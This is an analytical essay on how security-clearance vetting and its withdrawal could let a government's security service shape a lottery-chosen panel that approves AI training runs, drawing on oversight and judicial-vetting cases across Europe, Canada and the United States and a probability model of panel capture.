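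A system without clearances can still filter candidates. A candidate for the German panel needs the votes of a majority of the whole Bundestag, and in May 2025 it voted down candidates from two opposition parties, the far-right AfD and the Left. The majority did not have to prove that any of them was a security risk, but it acted in public, so voters could draw their own conclusions. They cannot do that when a service quietly reports doubts about someone.

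The British case shows that choosing the members of an oversight committee does not guarantee control over them. In 2020 the prime minister nominated every member of the Intelligence and Security Committee, and the government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to chair it. The members instead elected Julian Lewis, another Conservative, who won with opposition votes. His party then expelled him from its parliamentary group.

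Germany's and Britain's approaches would not transfer easily to a lottery. Both countries can skip the security check because voters, parties and colleagues have examined the candidates for years. A randomly chosen citizen has had no such scrutiny, so a panel that dropped the check would have to rely on other protections, as American courts do with jurors.

Most of these bodies also differ from a keyholder panel because they mainly review decisions after the event. A second Dutch body, the TIB, is a closer match. It consists mostly of former judges, and the services need its approval before they use their most intrusive powers, so its members can block an operation in advance, much like keyholders. But they judge whether an operation is lawful, while keyholders would have to judge whether a training run was safe.

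### When the security police investigated Berge Furre

In 1994 the Storting appointed the Lund Commission to investigate Norway's security police, the forerunner of PST. It found that the police had illegally watched and kept files on large numbers of people, especially on the left, from the end of the Second World War until the late 1980s. During the commission's inquiry, the security police investigated one of its members, Berge Furre, a historian and former member of parliament for the Socialist Left Party.

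FECL's *Minister Steps Back After New Snooping Scandal* (1996), by the Norwegian sociologist of law Thomas Mathiesen, describes how the police looked for information about Furre in the archives of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. They also wanted to know which Stasi documents the commission had seen. Statewatch's *Norway* reports that the police made four attempts to get information about Furre, all of which failed.

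There was little reason to suspect Furre. In 1983 he had attended a seminar against nuclear weapons in West Berlin, whose participants also demonstrated in East Berlin. The Stasi infiltrated the demonstration and collected information about him. According to Mathiesen, Furre had had no contact with official East German representatives since 1966.

The EOS Committee, then in its first year, revealed the investigation in December 1996. The head of the security police tried to defend it and then resigned. Grete Faremo, who had been justice minister during the investigation and had since moved to another ministry, also resigned. UPI (1996) reported that her critics blamed her for not stopping it. Mathiesen writes that officials in her ministry knew about the investigation, but that Furre's name had allegedly disappeared from the information before it reached her. Faremo now chairs the EOS Committee.

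It soon emerged that the security police had looked into several people besides Furre in a similar way, including the vice-chair of the parliamentary committee that was examining the Lund Commission's report.

The security police could have reasonably defended the investigation. The prosecuting authorities had approved it, and a commission member with secret ties to the Stasi would have been a serious problem. Ordinary clearance investigators also check for links with foreign states. But Furre had not agreed to any check, no independent person was in charge of it, and the police had an obvious interest in discrediting a man who was exposing their illegal work.

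If the commission's members had instead needed clearance from the security police before they started, the police could have used the same weak evidence to keep Furre off the commission. Nobody would have resigned, because the refusal would have looked routine. A commission investigating illegal files on left-wing Norwegians might then have had no left-wing members, partly because of those files.

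Norway's present system has not had that result. Åsa Elvik, a former member of parliament for Furre's party, joined the EOS Committee in 2024. Her appointment is some evidence that a clearance requirement can coexist with political variety, but it may also have happened because parliament chooses the members from different parties and its own administration decides on their clearances.

### The Danish accusation

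A similar scandal in Denmark turned out to be much smaller than it first seemed. In August 2020, after an investigation based on material from one or more whistleblowers, the board that oversees Denmark's defence intelligence service, the FE, accused the service of withholding key information from the board and giving it false information. The board also said that the FE had "unjustifiably processed information about an employee of the Oversight Board". The Local (2020) reported that people took this to mean the FE had spied on its own watchdog. The FE's head, Lars Findsen, and four other people had to step aside.

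The justice minister then set up a commission, which published its conclusions in December 2021. The FE Commission (2021) found that the accusation about the board's employee came down to two conversations inside the FE about a mistake in handling classified information. The FE had lawfully received the information about the incident and had good reason to share it with one of its employees, but not with a second, who also heard about it. The commission did not consider this typical of how the service treated personal information. It also found no basis for criticising the FE over the claim that it had misled the board.

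Outsiders can't easily decide between the board and the commission, because both full reports are secret. The commission's account is probably the better one, because the commission had access to everything the board had used and also questioned witnesses. By that account, the Danish case is not an example of a service spying on its overseers.

A security service can come to hold information about an overseer for good reasons. If a member of a keyholder panel misplaced a document, the service would need to know. Its officers might gossip about her, or remember the incident when she voted against something they wanted. A clearance file would give them much more information about her. The law could require the service to restrict access to keyholders' files and record everyone who opens them.

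### Would vetting have caught Arthur Porter?

The best-known argument for vetting overseers more thoroughly is the Canadian case of Arthur Porter. Porter was a cancer specialist who ran the McGill University Health Centre, a large hospital group in Montreal. He joined the Security Intelligence Review Committee (SIRC) in September 2008, and the Government of Canada's *Prime Minister Stephen Harper announces appointments Security Intelligence Review Committee* (2010) records his promotion to chair. As chair, he could see some of the country's most sensitive files.

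Porter resigned in November 2011 after a newspaper revealed his dealings with Ari Ben-Menashe, a middleman who claimed to have worked with Israeli intelligence. CTV News reports that the two had made a deal over a $120 million Russian development project. The deal, which fell through, would have given a company owned by Porter and his family the chance to manage infrastructure projects in Sierra Leone, where he was born.

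In 2013, Quebec's anti-corruption police issued a warrant for Arthur Porter's arrest on fraud-related charges over a hospital project, according to Global News' *Spy watchdog says no security concerns about ex-chair Arthur Porter*. Porter died in Panama in 2015 without standing trial, so no court decided whether he was guilty.

Accounts differ on how carefully anyone had checked Porter. CTV News describes a limited background check, but the government told parliament that the checks had been "robust" and had covered police, security and financial records. Porter boasted in his memoirs of his "heightened security clearance", according to CIPS's *The Rise and Fall of Arthur Porter*. Either a fairly serious check failed to stop him, as the government's account implies, or nobody checked him thoroughly.

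People who knew SIRC well also disagreed about whether a full check would have helped. Atkey thought that if Porter had been fully vetted, the prime minister "might not have appointed him". Chuck Strahl, who succeeded Porter as chair and was the first to go through the new process, thought vetting was unlikely to have flagged the alleged fraud. Democracy Astray (2013) quotes Strahl as calling the criticism "20/20 hindsight".

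They may both have been right, because there were two separate problems. Atkey's view is plausible for Porter's business interests in Africa. If Porter already had them when he joined, an investigator who asked about foreign connections could well have found them. The alleged fraud would have been much harder to find, because it concerned a hospital contract signed in 2010, two years after Porter's first appointment, and people who take bribes don't disclose them. A new check when he became chair, or regular checks afterwards, would have had a better chance of finding it than a single check in 2008.

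It is also doubtful whether a security clearance was the right tool. A clearance is supposed to protect secrets, and the government said there was no suggestion that Porter had mishandled any. SIRC was hurt by the embarrassment of having had an alleged fraudster in charge. A public register of members' business interests would have addressed that more directly. Journalists found the deal with Ben-Menashe without secret files, and they might have found it sooner if Porter had had to declare his companies. Lay keyholders could make a similar declaration without the security service having a say in who served.

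How Porter got the job may have mattered as much as the check. According to the CIPS review, he knew nothing about intelligence, had no political experience and was attracted by the title "Honourable", which privy councillors keep for life. A lottery would also pick people who knew nothing about the subject, but it would not favour people who wanted the status or had impressed a prime minister. It would sometimes pick a dishonest person, but that person would be one of twelve and would not become chair because of her connections.

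After Porter left, the prime minister's office gave CSIS a part in checking the people who would oversee it. One member had caused the scandal, and apparently no secrets had leaked, but the new rule applied to all later members. A keyholder panel that began with light checks could easily face a similar rule after its first embarrassing member, unless the law that created the panel had already settled who may investigate members and who decides whether to clear them.

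## Why have courts objected when security services vet judges?

Like keyholders, and unlike most intelligence overseers, judges make decisions that bind the government. A judge can acquit someone the state has prosecuted or refuse a request to tap a phone. She has to be independent of the executive, but she may need to read its secrets to decide a case. Several European governments have tried to make judges pass checks by a security agency, and constitutional courts in Croatia, Slovakia and Hungary have struck down some of the resulting laws.

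### A check on every Croatian judge

In 2018 Zdravko Mamić, a Croatian football executive, fled to Bosnia the day before a court in Osijek sentenced him to six and a half years in prison for fraud. *A Constitutional No to Periodic Security Vetting of Croatian Judges* (Čaić, 2023) recounts that Mamić then told a press conference he had bribed three judges of that court and had about fifty others on his payroll, including some on the Supreme Court. Police inquiries gave his story some support. In 2021 the State Judicial Council, which appoints and disciplines judges, lifted the immunity of the three Osijek judges, and police arrested them.

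Croatia already vetted some judges. According to N1's *Constitutional Court nullifies mandatory vetting for all judges every five years*, checks began in 2010 for judges handling organised crime and corruption, and expanded to first-time candidates in 2015. After Mamić's allegations, the president of the Osijek court used existing powers to have all the court's judges checked. The government wanted to go further, and in 2022 parliament passed a law requiring a check on every judge every five years.

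Under that law, the president of each court would send a request through the justice ministry to the Security and Intelligence Agency (SOA). The judge would fill in a questionnaire and consent to the check. SOA would then search official records and its own files, interview her and other people if it saw fit, and report within 90 days. Five Supreme Court judges, chosen by their colleagues, would make the final assessment, looking for a "security impediment", meaning facts showing that the judge had misused her office against the national interest or might do so. If they found one, the president of the Supreme Court would inform the people who could start disciplinary proceedings.

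SOA therefore could not dismiss a judge or make the final assessment. Norway similarly protects its intelligence overseers by having a security agency investigate them and someone else decide.

The government argued that the checks belonged with the other requirements for being a judge, and that they would gradually change the public's view of the courts as corrupt. A further bill, the Croatian Parliament's *PZ 280* (2022), made refusing consent a disciplinary offence, to strengthen judges' accountability. A better argument for vetting judges is that a judge who takes bribes or has a secret that someone can use against her is not independent either.

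Even some critics of the judiciary opposed the plan. The Centre for Democracy and Law Miko Tripalo (2021), a Croatian civil society group, estimated that up to a thousand judges would need a check under the first draft. Even if all of Mamić's allegations had been true and all the judges he meant were in that thousand, SOA would have had to investigate about 18 honest judges for each corrupt one. In its *Follow up on the recommendations in the 2022 Report* (2024), the centre complained that foreign legal experts had ignored the judiciary's bad reputation. But it opposed the checks because nobody could use SOA's reports as evidence, so the disciplinary body might be unable to act even when a report identified a corrupt judge.

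### The Venice Commission and the Constitutional Court

Croatia's justice minister asked the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe's member states, about a law that would have a security agency check every judge. Parliament passed the law without waiting for the advice. In its *Opinion on the introduction of the procedure of renewal of security vetting* (2022), the Commission pointed out that Croatian judges already had to declare their assets every year, received annual assessments from their court presidents, and could face disciplinary or criminal proceedings. It doubted that the courts' poor reputation and some individual cases justified checking everyone. It also feared that the public would trust the courts even less once a security agency was investigating the judges.

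If Croatia went ahead anyway, the commission wanted the ministry to stop handling the requests and judges to have access to the detailed results. It also wanted the law to specify how the five judges on the panel would be vetted, and it wanted unclear information to have no consequences for the person being checked. The commission objected to SOA keeping the files for 70 years. Under a similar rule, a 30-year-old who spent two years as a keyholder could have an official file on her debts and marriage until she was 100.

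Judges' organisations were more worried about abuse. The European Association of Judges, in its *Opinion for The Association of Croatian Judges on repeated security checks* (2022), warned that a government could misuse the checks to remove judges it disliked. It represents the people who would have faced the checks, so its opposition is unsurprising. The Croatian Constitutional Court's summary of the case, *Odluka Ustavnog suda Republike Hrvatske broj* (2023), lists the judges' association and the Supreme Court among the petitioners. The Supreme Court's petition is more telling because its own members would have made the final assessments.

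The Constitutional Court suspended the law in May 2022 and unanimously annulled it on 7 February 2023. According to Čaić, the court found that the government had not explained why every judge, even one under no suspicion, needed a check. The law treated all judges as suspects who had to clear themselves repeatedly to keep their jobs. The court thought this would in effect turn permanent appointments into a series of limited terms. It also saw no obvious way the checks would improve public opinion of the courts.

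The panel of Supreme Court judges was not enough to make the law constitutional. The law did not specify what standards the panel should apply, and the Constitutional Court was unsure whether judges were qualified to assess intelligence that SOA had gathered covertly from secret sources. Norway's parliament has a similar difficulty with NSM's files on its intelligence overseers. Giving the final decision to someone outside the security service would therefore not be enough to protect keyholders.

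But the court said that checks on judges could be legitimate in a democracy if the rules respected their independence. It also cited a case from Albania, in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted a review of the whole judiciary because corruption there was exceptionally widespread. A government that wants a similar review has to prove the problem with facts and cannot rely on public perception. The CEELI's *Guidelines on judicial vetting* (2024) likewise call for proof of a systematic problem before a country vets its judges. A new keyholder panel would have no history of corruption, so a government would need a different justification for vetting its members, presumably the secrets they would read.

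### Slovakia and the European Court of Human Rights

Slovakia's Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights disagreed about a much narrower check. In 2003 Slovakia passed a law creating a Special Court for corruption, organised crime and offences by senior officials. Its judges needed a top-secret clearance from the National Security Agency (NBÚ), which belonged to the executive, and had to leave the court if they stopped meeting the criteria. The agency was therefore vetting judges who could try its own director.

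In 2009 the Slovak Constitutional Court struck down the rules that had created the Special Court, by seven votes to six. It had several reasons, including the clearance requirement and the judges' unusually high pay. The majority thought the requirement gave the NBÚ, an executive agency, too much influence over who became a judge there, and gave judges too little chance to challenge its decisions. The dissenters considered the requirement legitimate. They argued that the country could have dealt with any worries about the NBÚ's power to withdraw a clearance without abolishing the court.

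A man convicted by the Special Court then argued before the European Court of Human Rights that his judges had not been independent. In *Fruni v. Slovakia* (2011), the European Court disagreed. It accepted that governments should not be able to remove judges during their term, and that the clearance requirement was the main difficulty in the case. But it found no sign that the NBÚ had ever withdrawn a clearance from a Special Court judge. A judge who lost clearance could have complained to a parliamentary committee, then to the Supreme Court and finally to the Constitutional Court. The judges were also career judges with unlimited terms, and higher courts could review their rulings.

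The Slovak court asked whether the arrangement fitted the country's constitution, but the European Court said that the European Convention on Human Rights does not require countries to follow any particular theory of the separation of powers. The European Court only had to decide whether this defendant had good reason to doubt these judges, so it looked at how the system had worked in practice.

The NBÚ went several years without withdrawing a judge's clearance, which is decent evidence that it was not purging the court. It is weaker evidence that the judges felt free to rule as they saw fit, because nobody would notice if a judge ruled cautiously to protect her clearance. A keyholder panel would find it harder to pass the European Court's test. Its first twelve members would have no record of good behaviour by the security service to rely on. A Special Court judge who lost her clearance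 could presumably go on working as a judge elsewhere, whereas a keyholder would lose the role altogether.

In 2014 Slovakia tried again on a larger scale, when Robert Fico's government had a clearance requirement for judges written into the constitution. That should have prevented the courts from overturning it, but the Constitutional Court struck it down on 30 January 2019. Liberties' *Slovakia* reports that the court found a conflict with the constitution's "implicit material core", meaning basic principles such as democracy, the rule of law and the separation of powers.

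The 2014 rule covered applicants for judgeships as well as sitting judges, so the ruling did more than protect judges from dismissal. It is the closest of these decisions to the situation of a citizen who has just been picked by lottery.

### Which judges, and who may start a check?

Hungary used to vet only a few judges, such as those who authorised secret surveillance. A 2013 law made it possible to vet nearly all judges by changing the definition of "employment" in the vetting rules to include service as a judge. Members of parliament remained generally exempt. The president of Hungary's supreme court, the Curia, challenged the law.

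The Hungarian Constitutional Court's *Decision 12/2017 (VI. 19.) AB* (2017) describes a vetting questionnaire for judges with almost fifty questions, including some about adultery, homosexual relationships, drinking and anything that someone could use for blackmail. A judge also had to name three people outside her family who could give an objective opinion of her. The security service could watch her and intercept her communications, and so might learn about the cases she was deciding. If a service monitored a keyholder this way during her term, it could learn how the panel was going to vote on the government's request.

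The Hungarian court held that vetting judges was not unconstitutional in itself, since the state has a duty to protect national security and a judge's circumstances could expose her to pressure. But it found no security interest that justified vetting all judges. Parliament had to specify which judges worked on sensitive cases or in sensitive positions. An administrative order had already limited the checks to court presidents, their deputies and investigating magistrates, but the court annulled the wording because the law itself still allowed checks on every judge.

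In an earlier case, decided in 2003, petitioners made the opposite argument, that parliament had violated the right to an independent and impartial court by failing to require vetting for all judges and prosecutors. The court rejected that argument too, finding that the constitution did not require universal vetting. By 2017 it had decided that the constitution did not permit universal vetting either.

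If the security service found a risk, the head of the national courts office could still keep the judge in her post. In its 2017 decision, the Hungarian court thought this power was "rather a formal one", because the head would have to take personal responsibility for ignoring an expert warning. The service could therefore end up deciding who served. Defenders of Orange County's sheriff and Canada's intelligence service stressed that the two only supplied information, but the Hungarian court's reasoning is a good reply. Few officials would want to explain why they had approved a keyholder with a warning in her file, especially if she later leaked something.

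The court also objected to how new reviews could be started. A clean result lasted five years, but the director of the security service could order a new review at any time without first telling the judge or her court president. The law listed grounds for a review, such as debt or new foreign ties, but introduced them with the words "in particular", so the director could add others. The court removed those words and took away the director's power to start a review, leaving that power with the official entitled to request the original check.

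### Three ways to give judges secrets

In 2024 Poland's justice minister asked ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, for advice on access to classified information. ODIHR's *Urgent Note on Judges and Prosecutors' Access to Classified Information, Security Clearance* (2024) sorts national practice into three models. The last column of the table applies each model to a keyholder panel.

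| Model | Examples | Equivalent for keyholders |
|---|---|---|
| Access by virtue of office: judges may see secrets because of their post, without a clearance | Bulgaria, Serbia, Slovenia, US federal judges | All twelve can read the relevant papers once they take office |
| Special clearance: judges who handle classified cases need one | Hungary, Norway | Every member who reads classified papers needs a clearance |
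| No access: the security service declassifies what the court may use | France, Italy | The panel sees only what the service releases |

ODIHR found that countries most commonly give judges access by virtue of their office, though it did not survey every country and some exempt only senior judges. It lists 17 EU countries, besides Croatia, whose national security agencies do not check judges or candidates. Germany, the Czech Republic, Italy and Portugal check candidates on request, while Denmark and the three Baltic states check them all. Belgium's government proposed checking every judge every five years, but withdrew the plan after the High Council of Justice criticised it.

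ODIHR advises against having a security service or any other executive body clear judges, because this could give the executive influence over the courts, or appear to. It prefers disciplinary and criminal penalties for leaks. If a country insists on clearances, ODIHR recommends limiting them to judges who need to see secrets, and perhaps to the two highest levels of classification. It also recommends that the security service not make the final decision.

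ODIHR's job is to protect human rights, and it does not compare how often judges leak under the three models. But so many governments would probably not have kept the exemption if judges had regularly leaked state secrets. The no-access model also avoids vetting, so the security service would no longer influence who the keyholders were. But the service would choose what they read, which is a serious drawback for a panel that is supposed to restrain the government.

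### Lay judges in Poland and Norway

Polish law gives lay judges, as well as professional ones, access to classified information by virtue of office. ODIHR reports that the law on classified information exempts both judges and "jurors" in the ordinary and military courts from clearance. These jurors are lay judges who sit and vote beside professionals. The exemption therefore doesn't depend on legal training or a judicial career, which supports treating lay keyholders the same way.

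The support is limited, though, because local councils elect the lay judges in ordinary courts rather than drawing them at random, and a professional judge runs the hearing. Most lay judges probably never see a classified document, so the exemption is weak evidence about how well lay people keep secrets.

Norway's law on the courts allows only judges "who have the necessary clearance" to take part in cases involving classified information. Supreme Court judges need no clearance, so the rule mainly affects the lower courts. Lay judges also sit in those courts, but the English wording of the rule mentions only "judges", so it is unclear whether the rule covers them. It would be worth finding out before drafting a keyholder law, because Norwegian courts draw their lay judges at random from lists that local councils have approved. If the rule does cover them, Norway already has to combine random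 selection with a clearance requirement.

### How far the reasoning reaches

The courts' concern about who does the checking applies almost unchanged to keyholders, because the panel must also be able to refuse the government.

The courts' objection to mass vetting applies much less to keyholders. Most judges handle burglaries, divorces and unpaid bills, so Croatia and Hungary had no good reason to check all of them for security risks. But all twelve keyholders might read classified test results. Under the Hungarian court's approach, they would probably count as people in sensitive positions, whom parliament may vet if it writes the rules carefully.

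Much of the reasoning also depends on judges having long careers. A judge who expects another check in five years may hesitate to annoy the people who will carry it out. A keyholder with a two-year term would never reach a second regular check, and she would lose far less by being removed than a judge who loses her profession. Her removal could still change the result of a vote, so the Hungarian ban on reviews started by the security service would matter just as much on a panel. Consent also differs, because a Croatian judge who refused to sign the form would have risked punishment, while a citizen could decline to serve, unless the law made service compulsory.

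The Venice Commission was able to tell Croatia to rely on asset declarations, annual assessments and disciplinary proceedings instead of vetting because judges were already subject to them. A citizen who has just been chosen by lottery has been through none of these. She could declare her assets, and criminal penalties for leaking or taking bribes would apply to her as they do to a judge. But the threat of professional discipline would mean little to her because she would be going back to her old job anyway.

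A keyholder's lack of judicial training is probably less important. The three judges arrested in the Mamić case had training, supervision and a career to lose, and if the allegations against them are true, none of that stopped them from taking bribes. Training would help a keyholder more with handling documents safely than with resisting bribes, and the panel's staff could teach her to handle documents.

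Judges won these cases because their constitutions guarantee their independence. A panel created by an ordinary law would have no such guarantee. Čaić complains that the Croatian Constitutional Court, which was strict about vetting judges, has been highly deferential to SOA's assessments of foreigners in immigration and citizenship cases. Courts might treat a keyholder whom the service had rejected more like one of those foreigners than like a judge, unless the law creating the panel gave its members comparable protection.

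## How much control does the power to refuse or withdraw clearance give?

The Croatian and Hungarian courts worried that a security service could gain influence over judges by deciding which of them were fit to serve. A service's influence over a citizens' panel would depend on how many people it refuses, how well it chooses whom to refuse, and how many votes the government needs. The number of people it would have to refuse can be estimated roughly with a simple calculation.

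### Filtering the lottery

Suppose a share p of citizens are compliant, meaning they would approve whatever the executive asked for, and the rest would judge each request on its merits. Suppose also that the security service clears every compliant candidate but refuses a fraction r of the others.

Take p = 0.3 and r = 0.5. Of every 100 people drawn, 30 are compliant and 70 are not. The service refuses 35 of the 70, which leaves 65 people. The 30 compliant ones now make up 46% of the candidates instead of 30%. In general, the compliant share after vetting is:

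p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r))

The twelve seats go to the first twelve people in the draw who pass. The executive can get anything approved if at least nine of them are compliant, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of that. The table uses p = 0.3 throughout. Its last column shows the result if a bare majority of seven could approve a run.

| Share of the others refused (r) | Share of all candidates refused | Refusals while filling twelve seats | Average number of compliant members | Chance of nine or more | Chance of seven or more |
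|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 3.6 | 0.17% | 3.9% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 2 | 4.2 | 0.55% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 6 or 7 | 5.5 | 4.2% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 15 | 8.2 | 44% | 85% |

A mild filter does little to overcome the nine-vote rule. Refusing one in five non-compliant candidates triples the chance of a compliant panel, but only from about 1 in 590 to 1 in 180. An average panel still has fewer than five compliant members, so the executive needs a very unlikely draw to reach nine. If the service refuses four in five, the average rises to 8.2, and nine is an ordinary result. The threshold works because it is far above the number of compliant people a lottery normally produces, and a strong enough filter raises that number close to the threshold.

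A government willing to wait could also try again with each new panel. Two-year terms would produce five panels in a decade, and at r = 0.5 the probability that at least one of them is compliant is about 20%.

The 30% is invented, and the results are sensitive to it. If half of all citizens were compliant, perhaps because the government was popular or the country was at war, the chance would be 7% with no filter, 14% at r = 0.2 and 39% at r = 0.5.

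The nine-vote rule gives less protection against a service that wants to stop a run, for example one proposed by a company it distrusts, because only four members need to refuse. If 10% of citizens would refuse every run, 2.6% of unfiltered panels would include at least four of them. A service that denied clearance to half of the other citizens would raise this to 16%.

### What the calculation takes for granted

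Above all, the calculation assumes that the service can tell who is compliant. If it couldn't tell at all, it would refuse compliant and other candidates at the same rate, and the compliant share would stay at 30% however many people it turned away. If it could tell only imperfectly, and refused 80% of the others but also 40% of the compliant by mistake, the chance of a compliant panel would be 15% instead of 44%, and the service would have refused 68% of all candidates.

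A real service would be guessing from indirect evidence such as a candidate's job, her party membership or an arrest at a protest. This evidence might identify committed activists quite well. It would be much less useful for identifying a quiet accountant who had never joined anything but would refuse to sign a document she thought was wrong.

The calculation also assumes that each member decides independently. Twelve people who met for two years would influence one another, and a persuasive sceptic could win over some of the compliant members, or the reverse. The calculation further assumes that the service can refuse as many people as it likes without losing an appeal.

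Finally, the table covers only requests that no fair-minded person would approve. The government would need to pack the panel to get approval for something like the AI-enabled coup that Forethought describes, but not for many ordinary training runs, which fair-minded keyholders would approve anyway.

### Could outsiders notice?

A service that turned away 15 people to fill 12 seats would attract attention in any country that published the figures. One that refused 14% of candidates could probably explain it, because even honest vetting of randomly chosen people would produce more refusals than ordinary job vetting does. But refusing so few would give the government little control over who holds the keys. Refusing enough people to gain more control would be conspicuous if the totals were published, which is a good argument for publishing them, along with the number of people left waiting.

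Showing that the people refused clearance had anything political in common would be harder, because the *Castaneda* test works only on recorded traits. Keeping a register of people who would defy their government would be unwise, since the service could use it to decide whom to refuse.

An anonymous survey might get round this. Before vetting began, a statistics office could ask everyone in the draw how far they trusted the government and the security service. It would keep the answers from the service and publish only a comparison of the people cleared with the people refused. If the answers perfectly distinguished compliant people from the rest, the strong filter in the table would be detectable on the first panel. All 15 refusals would come from the 70% of people who were not compliant, which would have about a 0.5% chance of happening if the service were not filtering for compliance.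 The mild filter produces only two refusals per panel, so the same evidence would take about 14 years to collect. Real answers would be less reliable, because people who distrust the security service may suspect that it will see what they wrote.

### Removing a member during her term

A service that can withdraw clearances can act after the members have spoken and perhaps voted, so it does not have to guess their views. It also needs to remove only a few people. Suppose that eight of the twelve favour a run and four oppose it, leaving the government one vote short. How much the service gains by removing an opponent depends on how the law treats the empty seat.

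If the next person in the draw takes the seat, she has a 30% chance of being compliant and supplying the ninth vote. A service that could do this three times would succeed 66% of the time. If the seat stays empty and the law requires approval from three-quarters of the remaining members, the service needs to remove two opponents, since eight votes out of ten are enough. If the seat stays empty but the law still requires nine votes, removing opponents does not help the government, but the service could block every future run by removing any four members.

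Under the first two rules, one, two or three well-chosen withdrawals could have the same effect as about 15 refusals before the panel met. A few withdrawals over two years would not look strange, because some members really would mishandle documents. The other members would also see that a colleague had lost clearance after voting no, which might make further withdrawals unnecessary.

A keyholder who lost her clearance could appeal, but the vote would usually be over before she got it back, unless the law suspended the vote or let her keep her key during the appeal.

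### How far American courts will look

In the United States, a citizen denied clearance might not get a hearing at all. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Department of Navy v. Egan* (1988). Egan worked at a naval facility, and the Navy refused to clear him because of his criminal convictions, his failure to list some of them, and his drinking. He replied that he had already been punished for his crimes and had thought the form asked only about the past seven years. He lost his job because he had no clearance, and he appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' disputes.

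The Supreme Court held that the board could not examine whether the Navy's decision was right. The court reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that an outside body without expertise in protecting secrets cannot sensibly review that prediction. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and the Constitution gives the president power to control access to national security information. The board could check only whether the Navy had refused the clearance, whether the job required one and whether officials had followed the proper procedure.

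Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argues that officials and scholars have read far too much into the decision. The case began as a dispute over what Congress intended in a federal employment statute, and the court's remarks on presidential power went beyond that question. Fisher has a point about the history, but lower courts have mostly read those remarks broadly.

In October 2024, the appeals court in Washington went furthest in refusing to review clearance decisions. Jason Lee, an FBI intelligence officer of Chinese ancestry, lost his clearance after failing three lie-detector tests. He said the real reasons were his race, his national origin and his comments to journalists about the FBI's testing practices. *Lee v. Garland* (Katsas, 2024) held that judges could not hear any of these claims, even those based on the Constitution, because they would have to examine the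 officials' motives, which *Egan* forbids. A keyholder who said she had lost her clearance because of her vote would also be asking a court to examine officials' motives.

Delaying a clearance may be equally well protected from legal challenge. In April 2026 another appeals court left in place the dismissal of a former Homeland Security employee's lawsuit alleging that his clearance was stalled in retaliation for a discrimination complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

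American courts sometimes review how officials reached a clearance decision. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed to consider whether investigators could lawfully ask employees about drug use and mental health, though it then allowed the questions. In 2012 it said that an FBI employee could sue if colleagues had knowingly given false information about him to the people who handled clearances. So a keyholder could perhaps sue an official who knowingly reported false information about her, but not vetting officers who drew an unfair conclusion from true information.

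Katsas also noted more than once that Congress had not tried to restrict the executive's discretion over clearance decisions or to let courts review them. This suggests the law creating a keyholder panel could set its own standards for removing members and send disputes to a judge. The government would probably reply that Congress cannot take away a power the Constitution gives the president, and no court has settled the question.

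### Lawyers and former officials since 2025

For many years these rulings mattered mainly to federal employees and contractors. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to withdraw the clearances of named people, including Joe Biden and his family, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, former Republican congresswoman Liz Cheney and New York attorney general Letitia James, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). In August 2025 the administration said it was withdrawing the clearances of another 37 current and former national security officials, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*.

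Biden stopped intelligence briefings for Trump, his rival, in 2021, and Trump did the same to him in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Revokes Former SECAF Kendall’s Security Clearance*. But those briefings were a courtesy to former presidents, and neither man needed them to do a job.

Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer, did need his clearance. He had held it for more than two decades and used it to represent government employees in cases involving secrets. One client was the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. A month later he was on Trump's list, and several agencies told him he could no longer see classified documents, including some he had filed himself.

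In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to restore Zaid's access while the case continued. Judge Amir Ali accepted that courts cannot review the merits of a clearance decision. But the government admitted that no agency had assessed Zaid individually, and the president's memorandum never mentioned national security, only the "national interest". Ali found that Zaid lost his clearance solely because he had represented clients opposed to the government. He concluded that the withdrawal had probably violated Zaid's freedom of speech, his right to a fair procedure, and his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

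The administration had also issued orders against four large law firms, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The orders were meant to suspend the lawyers' clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms (Washington Examiner, *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*). Howell (2025) wrote in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* that no president had issued such an order before. All four firms won in 2025, each before a different judge.

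In March 2026 the government told the court that it would drop its appeals against the law firms, then changed its mind. The Washington appeals court heard those appeals and Zaid's on 14 May. The government argued that no court could review an order refusing clearances, even if it targeted all Catholics, Jews, Asians or Hispanics (Curriden, 2026, *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*). Its lawyer said the same of a president's decision to withdraw someone's clearance for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). The Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) listed Zaid's appeal as undecided in late June.

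Zaid's victory would give a keyholder only limited protection. He won largely because the government had openly skipped the usual procedure. A more careful government could open an ordinary investigation, have trained officials write an assessment and withdraw the clearance on that basis. Under *Lee*, a court might then refuse to examine why the investigation was opened. Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reports that the administration promised to obey the order in Zaid's case but did not rule out withdrawing his clearance again for new reasons.

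Other parts of the ruling would be hard to apply to keyholders. Zaid's claim to a fair procedure depended on damage to both his career and his reputation. The president had called him a "sleazeball" and suggested suing him for treason. A keyholder who lost her clearance quietly and went back to her old job might not be able to show either kind of damage. Her free speech claim would also be uncertain. In a 2011 case about a Nevada city councillor, the Supreme Court held that a legislator's vote is not protected speech, and judges might well treat a keyholder's signature the same way.

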